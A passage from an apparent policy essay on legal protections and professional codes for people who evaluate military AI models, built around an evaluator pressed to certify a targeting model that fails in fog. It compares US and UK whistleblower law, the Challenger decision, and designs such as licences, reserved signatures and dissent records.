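Most AI evaluators are probably too junior to be moved into Schedule Policy/Career. MeriTalk's *Trump Signs Executive Order Transferring 8,000 Feds Into Schedule Policy/Career* reports that 97% of the posts are at GS-15, the top ordinary grade, or higher. But the White House list includes a special projects lead in the Pentagon's chief AI office, policy advisers at NIST, and several operations research analysts in the Air Force, whose occupation can involve analysing tests. A junior evaluator may therefore keep full protection while the senior official who would have backed the fog report can be dismissed without appeal.

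The list could grow. The personnel office first estimated 50,000 posts. WXXI News' *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* (2026) reports that the administration had not ruled out an expansion, although an official told MeriTalk that none was currently planned. Bednar suspects the government began with supervisors to improve its chances in court. Unions and other groups were already suing in June, arguing in part that the president cannot take away job protection without notice and a hearing.

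### Would the new AI laws help?

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025. It would protect people who report a breach of federal law involving AI or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security. Under the second provision, the company engineer would not have to identify a broken rule to report that managers had ignored the fog results. The danger would still have to be substantial and specific, so the shortage of fog trials would remain a problem.

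The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover reports to a supervisor, a regulator, the attorney general or Congress, but not to the press. An employee who faced reprisal could complain to the Labor Department, and could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. Companies could not use contracts to make staff give up these rights. This ban responds to restrictive exit agreements at AI companies, which Senator Grassley criticises in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

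The bill would probably not protect the captain or the civil servant. Its U.S. Senate text defines an employer as a "person" engaged in commerce who pays for work, and does not mention government agencies. Courts usually assume that "person" in a federal statute excludes the government unless Congress indicates otherwise. The bill had not become law by early August 2026, when Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted AI law, an act on intimate images and deepfakes.

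California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of companies that train the largest AI models if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them when they tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person in the company about a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made a report monthly updates on it.

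The act does not cover federal or state employees, and it would rarely help the engineer with a targeting model. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes lawful federal government activity. The act was written for dangers such as a model that helps somebody build a biological weapon, so a researcher at a large AI company who found that kind of danger would have much better protection than one who found that a model misidentified lorries.

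### Britain

For the workers it covers, British whistleblower law protects reports of danger to people abroad better than American law does. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker can disclose that the health or safety of "any individual" is likely to be endangered, if they reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. No rule has to be broken, and the danger can be abroad. A civil servant or company engineer could therefore report a danger to a foreign lorry driver without having to argue that he belongs to the British public.

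The law excludes the armed forces and staff of the three main intelligence agencies, so it does not cover the captain. A soldier can use internal channels and the service complaints system, but cannot take a whistleblowing claim to an employment tribunal. The Armed Forces Commissioner, a post Parliament created in 2025, deals mainly with the welfare of service personnel and their families, so a complaint about a test result would fit the role poorly.

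Even a covered worker loses protection if the disclosure is a crime. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, an official or government contractor who makes a damaging disclosure of defence information without authority can go to prison for up to two years. For members of the intelligence agencies, prosecutors do not need to prove damage. In *R v Shayler* (2002), which concerned a former MI5 officer, the House of Lords confirmed that the act contains no public interest defence. An enemy could use a leaked report that a model detects objects poorly in fog to decide when to move its vehicles, so a prosecutor could easily argue that the leak damaged the armed forces.

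Sending secrets to a member of Parliament is no safer in law. In 1984 Clive Ponting, a Ministry of Defence official, sent an MP documents about the sinking of the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano*. A jury acquitted him under the previous act, although the judge had rejected his argument that disclosure was in the interests of the state. Parliament then passed the 1989 act, which omitted the phrase Ponting had relied on.

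The law can protect staff who disclose unclassified information. Josie Stewart, a Foreign Office official, gave the BBC information about the chaotic evacuation from Afghanistan in 2021. The department withdrew her security clearance and then dismissed her because she no longer had one. In 2025 an employment tribunal ruled that the dismissal was unfair and that the law protected her disclosure. The tribunal was willing to examine why she had lost her clearance, which *Egan* normally prevents in the United States.

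The government has also proposed a legal duty of candour for public authorities and officials. The bill takes its name from the 1989 Hillsborough football disaster, after which police gave a false account of how fans died. As introduced in September 2025, it would require officials to cooperate truthfully with inquiries and investigations, with criminal penalties for serious breaches, and require public bodies to adopt codes of ethical conduct. In January 2026 ministers postponed its next stage in the House of Commons because bereaved families objected to how it treated the intelligence agencies.

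The proposed duty would mainly help after something had gone wrong. If an inquiry examined a mistaken strike, an official who hid the fog results could face prosecution. But there is no inquiry when the superior asks for the signature, so the evaluator would have to rely on the new code of conduct. How much the code helped would depend on what the ministry wrote in it.

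## Should an outside professional code bind these staff?

There is a good case for an outside code that governs what specialists may certify, but a much weaker one for a code that lets them decide whether the armed forces may use a system. The narrower code would cover the request made by the evaluator's superior, who wants a signature on a judgement about fog.

### The case for a code

A commander who watches a demonstration on a clear day can't tell how the model will perform in fog, and neither can a voter. The evaluator knows that it performed badly in fog and that there have been too few trials to measure how badly.

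Secrecy makes the evaluator's honesty matter more. When a commercial product fails, customers complain, journalists investigate and injured people sue. People who use a classified model can't discuss its faults in public, and if it contributes to a lorry driver's death, his family may never learn that software was involved.

Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992), in *Engineering Codes of Ethics*, describe a case in which a company reversed its experts' correct advice. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, unanimously recommended against launching *Challenger* the next morning. The launch site would be close to freezing, the seals in the boosters seemed to work less well in the cold, and there had been almost no testing below 40°F (4°C). The company passed this advice to NASA, which would not launch without the company's approval but urged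 it to reconsider. Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, agreed with his engineers until his boss asked him to think like a manager rather than an engineer. He then changed his mind, and the launch went ahead. The shuttle exploded during lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

Lund, like the evaluator, had sketchy evidence of a failure in weather that few tests had covered. Luegenbiehl and Davis think he should have answered as an engineer, and they describe a code of ethics as a "contract between professionals" that makes such answers possible. If an engineer objects on personal grounds, the employer can treat the objection as a quirk and find someone who doesn't share it. That is harder when every engineer would object. But this works only if engineers generally follow the code, which they say is otherwise a "dead letter".

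### What one refusal achieves

Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021) apply a similar argument to AI in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*. In a social dilemma, society would do best if everyone behaved in a certain way, but individuals don't because each would lose too much by doing so. A developer who finds that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities may want to fix it, even if it then performs less well. But the developer's main interest is keeping the job, and the company can replace anyone who refuses to continue.

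One proposal is a compulsory licence for everyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI, with a shared code and a national register. If a developer refused work that broke the code, the employer would then expect any replacement to refuse as well. The proposal was written about companies, but a programme office with a deadline can also ask someone else to do the work.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the evaluator refuses to sign, and the superior has time to ask four other qualified people. The refusal delays the system only if all four refuse too. If each decides independently and refuses with probability r, then:

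chance of delay = r × r × r × r = r⁴

The table gives the result for four possible replacements, and for ten.

| Situation | Chance that each replacement refuses | Chance of delay with 4 replacements | Chance of delay with 10 replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacements are free to accept | 10% | 0.01% | Almost zero |
| All share a duty to refuse, and most keep it | 80% | 41% | 11% |
| All share the duty, and nearly all keep it | 95% | 81% | 60% |

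When replacements are free to accept, an evaluator who refuses to sign risks a career for a one in 10,000 chance of delaying the system. A sensible person might therefore sign, even if all five people would have preferred that nobody did. A shared duty to refuse raises the chance of delay to 41%, but that chance falls to 11% if the superior can ask ten people. A licence therefore helps partly by limiting how many people are allowed to sign.

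The decisions would not be independent. People who had all read the same fog results would tend to agree, which would make a delay more likely, but a superior would probably start with whoever seemed most willing. The calculation is also the same if the evaluators are wrong, and their shared duty then delays a system that troops need.

Strümke and colleagues expect that licensed developers who refused work would have very little chance of being replaced. This seems optimistic, because when one Navy nurse refused to force-feed prisoners, the Navy had other licensed nurses willing to do it. Strümke and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of professional codes is uncertain and that it is hard to define who counts as an AI developer.

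Companies face the same dilemma. A commentary in Fortune (2026) notes that the Pentagon had to look elsewhere for AI after Anthropic refused its terms. Other suppliers were available. The Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) calls for rules that do not leave "principled companies to stand alone". Strümke and colleagues would start with the staff, because a company that could find nobody to do unethical work would not have to choose between doing it and losing business. But a great many people would have to take part. About 600 Google employees petitioned against classified work, and the company still signed its contract.

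### Do elected governments have a right to be wrong?

Opponents of a code can reply that nobody elected the profession. Democracies have good reason to worry about who controls their armed forces. The Ashbrook Center's *Huntington's The Soldier and the State at Fifty* (2007) describes the political scientist Peter Feaver's view of the basic problem, which is that a society creates an armed force because it fears others and then has to fear that force too.

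Samuel Huntington's 1957 book *The Soldier and the State* gave the classic answer. The Ashbrook Center's *Democracy at Arms* describes that answer as a bargain in which civilians leave military matters to professional officers, who in return obey any civilian group that holds legitimate authority. In a passage quoted in Boston Review, Huntington says each level of the military must be able to command "instantaneous and loyal" obedience.

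The bargain may appeal to an evaluator because it seems to leave technical questions to the experts, but Feaver doubts that it describes what happens. In *Armed servants*, Feaver (2003) treats civilians as an employer and the military as an agent whose obedience depends on whether civilians are likely to catch and punish misbehaviour. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* summarises his evidence that civilians habitually intruded into military matters during the Cold War.

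In a 2021 article that the National Defense University uses to teach senior American officers, Feaver and the historian Richard Kohn say that civilian leaders decide which decisions are theirs and which are the military's. These leaders "have a right to be wrong", because voters choose and can remove them. Feaver and Kohn say officers may disobey an illegal order, but not one they consider immoral or unwise if it is legal. On this view, if the defence secretary knows that the model fails in fog and decides the unit needs it anyway, a society of AI evaluators has no standing to stop him.

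The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits on similar grounds, and Small Wars Journal complains that the company accepts some military uses but wants guardrails "it authored itself". More people would help write a professional society's code than a company policy, but the public would not have elected them either.

This objection works against a code that lets specialists veto the use of a system, but not against one that only requires them to report honestly. Feaver and Kohn themselves expect officers to give candid advice before a decision, and they criticise those who hide or omit information. A government cannot sensibly use its right to be wrong about a risk it hasn't been told about. The evaluator's superior is also unelected, so if the superior gets the signature and the fog results go no further, no elected official has decided anything about them.

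A legislature could also give a code the mandate it lacks by writing the code's main duties into law, as Congress did for the independence of military lawyers. That mandate would fully cover the text the legislature approves, but not changes the profession later makes by itself.

A related objection is that the prospect of refusals could damage trust. Feaver and Kohn write that American generals have no tradition of resigning in protest, and argue that one would lead presidents to choose pliable generals and consult them less honestly. A programme manager who feared refusals could likewise choose testers who always sign. *The Irony of American Civil-Military Relations* (2015) reports a similar view from the scholar Jim Golby, who thinks it matters more whether officers gave candid advice beforehand than whether they should resign afterwards.

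The best reply is to have somebody other than the programme manager choose the testers. That would remove the simplest way to get a compliant tester, although a senior official could still appoint a compliant person to choose them. Looking back in *Right or Wrong*, Feaver (2025) accepts that the right to be wrong strains military professionalism, and urges scholars to strengthen the norms that build trust between officers and civilians. A clear rule on what testers will and won't sign could be one of those norms, since a commander would know about it before any dispute began.

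### Secrecy, missing standards and people who leave

An outside body could not enforce a code in classified work without seeing classified evidence, so some of its members would need security clearances. Someone outside the department would have to control those clearances. Otherwise, the department could remove a troublesome member by withdrawing their clearance, and courts seldom examine such decisions.

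There is also no agreed standard for when a model is safe enough. Lund had the same difficulty, because no manual of safety specifications covered such a new use of the seals. But he didn't need a manual to know that they had hardly been tested in the cold. Similarly, a rule could forbid certifying a model for conditions where no threshold has been set or too few trials have been run, without defining "safe". The rule would not settle how many errors are acceptable, so this reply works only for a code about certification.

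Such a code would need careful wording. Luegenbiehl and Davis point out that in 1954 the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers required engineers, in their own work, to guard against conditions "dangerous or threatening to life, limb or property". Later versions protected "the public", which left it unclear whether Lund's duty extended to the astronauts. The older wording would plainly cover a foreign lorry driver, and a code for AI evaluators could copy it.

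Finally, a strict code might drive careful people out of military work and leave it to others. Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt, in *Taming the Killer Robot*, make this argument against an international ban on autonomous weapons. They say contractors for democratic armed forces have strong reasons to abandon untrustworthy systems, while the militias and paramilitary groups that would ignore a ban may not. The same could happen on a smaller scale if a professional code forbade testing targeting models. When anthropologists objected to the Human Terrain System, the Army kept it running for years, mostly with people from other fields.

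A code about certification would probably have the opposite effect. Andreas Kirsch left Google DeepMind partly because he thought the models weren't robust enough for military use. Someone with his concerns might stay in a job where they could record them in a test report and refuse to sign anything that contradicted it. Nobody has tested this, and a licensing exam could still deter good candidates when the Pentagon's test office is already short of people. The reply is therefore more convincing for a narrow duty on certification than for a licence.

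### Does the military already have a code?

Another argument against an outside code is that the armed forces are already a profession. *The Soldier and the State* made this case in 1957, and the Australian Army still relies on it. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, published by the army's research centre, cites the army chief's view that the profession rests on a unique area of work, expertise and self-regulation. Soldiers accept the risk of death, and society gives them trust and some autonomy in return. An officer who signs a misleading test report betrays that trust, whether or not a computing society's code forbids it.

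A military code has advantages. The people who write it know the work and have clearances, and it can become part of ordinary training. The Australian article describes how Australian gunners let a computer calculate firing data, but somebody must check the result by hand against maps and safety limits before they fire. The check is routine, so nobody needs courage to insist on it. An army could make a poor-visibility test routine in the same way.

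Galliott and colleagues go further and say that democratic armed forces already test new technology as strictly as civilian industry does, because their own tactical needs require it. This is more convincing for a fault such as missing enemy vehicles in fog than for one such as marking civilian lorries as military, because a commander has a stronger tactical reason to care about the first. The claim is also harder to accept in the case of the United States, given the cuts to the Pentagon's test office.

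The military profession's rules for AI are also unfinished. The Australian article recommends writing ethical principles for AI into doctrine, appointing "AI officers" and setting up internal ethics boards, none of which would be needed if the existing code were enough. A military code would not cover the company engineer, and it would cover a civil servant only if the department said so. It would cover the captain, but the people who enforce it are in the chain of command. Feaver and Kohn say that military professionalism requires ethical conduct, but they do not accept ethical objections as grounds for disobeying a lawful order. The military's own code therefore supports an honest captain until a superior gives a lawful order that conflicts with it.

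### Four possible designs

The table compares four ways to give evaluators a norm that could still bind them when an order conflicts with it. It assumes that a legislature enacts each one as a statute, because the Pentagon's waiver board could otherwise set it aside. All four would then pass the test of applying without the evaluator's consent, so the table covers only the other three tests.

| Design | Is the duty definite? | Is there a penalty? | Does it protect those who comply? |
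|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for named roles | Yes, if it bars certifying untested conditions | Loss of the licence | Partly, because replacements have the same duty |
| Reserved signature | Yes | The law would need to penalise fielding without it | Yes, if the superior cannot remove the signatory |
| Dissent record sent to the legislature | Yes, for officials who must forward it | The law would need to penalise blocking or editing it | Partly, because it identifies the dissenter |
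| Cleared ethics board outside the command | Only if its rulings are binding | Only if its rulings are binding | Yes, if the law protects people who follow a ruling |

A licence would cover everyone in certain roles, such as the Pentagon's AI testers and risk specialists. Davis argues in *Ethics and engineering* that people who claim to be engineers commit themselves to the engineering code, even if they never promised to follow it. A licence would turn that moral commitment into a legal one.

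A statutory licence would help the captain most. An order to certify the model for fog would be unlawful because it would conflict with a statute, whereas an order that conflicts only with a society's code is not. The civil servant could also point to a law they would break by obeying, and the engineer could tell a manager that any licensed colleague would have to refuse too. But a licence would take years to set up, and the department could avoid it by giving the work to someone in a different role. The licence would also need a separate ban on reprisals, since a superior can punish a person without replacing them.

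**A reserved signature** would mean that no unit could receive the model until a named specialist had signed the technical findings. Submarine certification works somewhat like this. The safeguard can fail if the specialist's employer applies pressure. Before the *Challenger* launch, NASA waited for the company's approval, but Lund's boss talked him out of his objection. The signatory should therefore work for a different organisation from the one running the programme, ideally for a fixed term.

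To respect the government's right to be wrong, the law could let a senior official issue a written override when a signature is missing. If the evaluator were the signatory, the law would require the evaluator's own finding, so the superior could no longer solve the problem by changing the wording to "the programme office considers the model fit for use". The superior would have to arrange more fog trials, limit the model to clear weather or ask for an override. If somebody else were the signatory, the evaluator would only have to make sure that person saw the fog results.

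**A dissent record** would let the evaluator write a short technical objection that officials would have to send unedited to a legislative committee. The directors of the American nuclear laboratories already have a similar right for their annual assessments. Feaver and Kohn describe Congress as part of the civilian control of the military, which is a good constitutional argument for such a record. Senior officers already promise under oath to give Congress their personal opinion if it asks, although the executive branch may see this as insubordination. If the objection were sent automatically, the evaluator would not have to go around a superior.

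The superior could still field the model that week. In a small team, the record would also identify the evaluator, so it would need the same protection as a whistleblower's disclosure. A committee that received hundreds of objections would read few of them, so the law should probably cover only systems that inform the use of force. In Britain, Parliament would have to decide who could read secret objections, because the committee it trusts with such material mainly oversees the intelligence agencies.

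**A cleared ethics board** could review the fog results and rule on whether the evaluator had to sign. It would suit disputes that no written rule covered. It should be outside the command because, as Strümke and colleagues explain, an ethicist who works for the same employer as the developers faces the same dilemma as they do. The internal boards that the Australian article proposes would have this weakness. An outside board would still depend on clearances, and the armed forces might fill it with sympathetic members, as happened with the psychologists' task force. If its rulings were only advisory, like those of the British ethics panel, the evaluator could still be ordered to sign.

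The reserved signature and the dissent record would work best together, and neither requires a new profession. If an official approved the model without the evaluator's signature, the committee would receive the evaluator's findings along with the official's name and reasons. The unit might still get the model on time, but the evaluator would not have called it fit for use.
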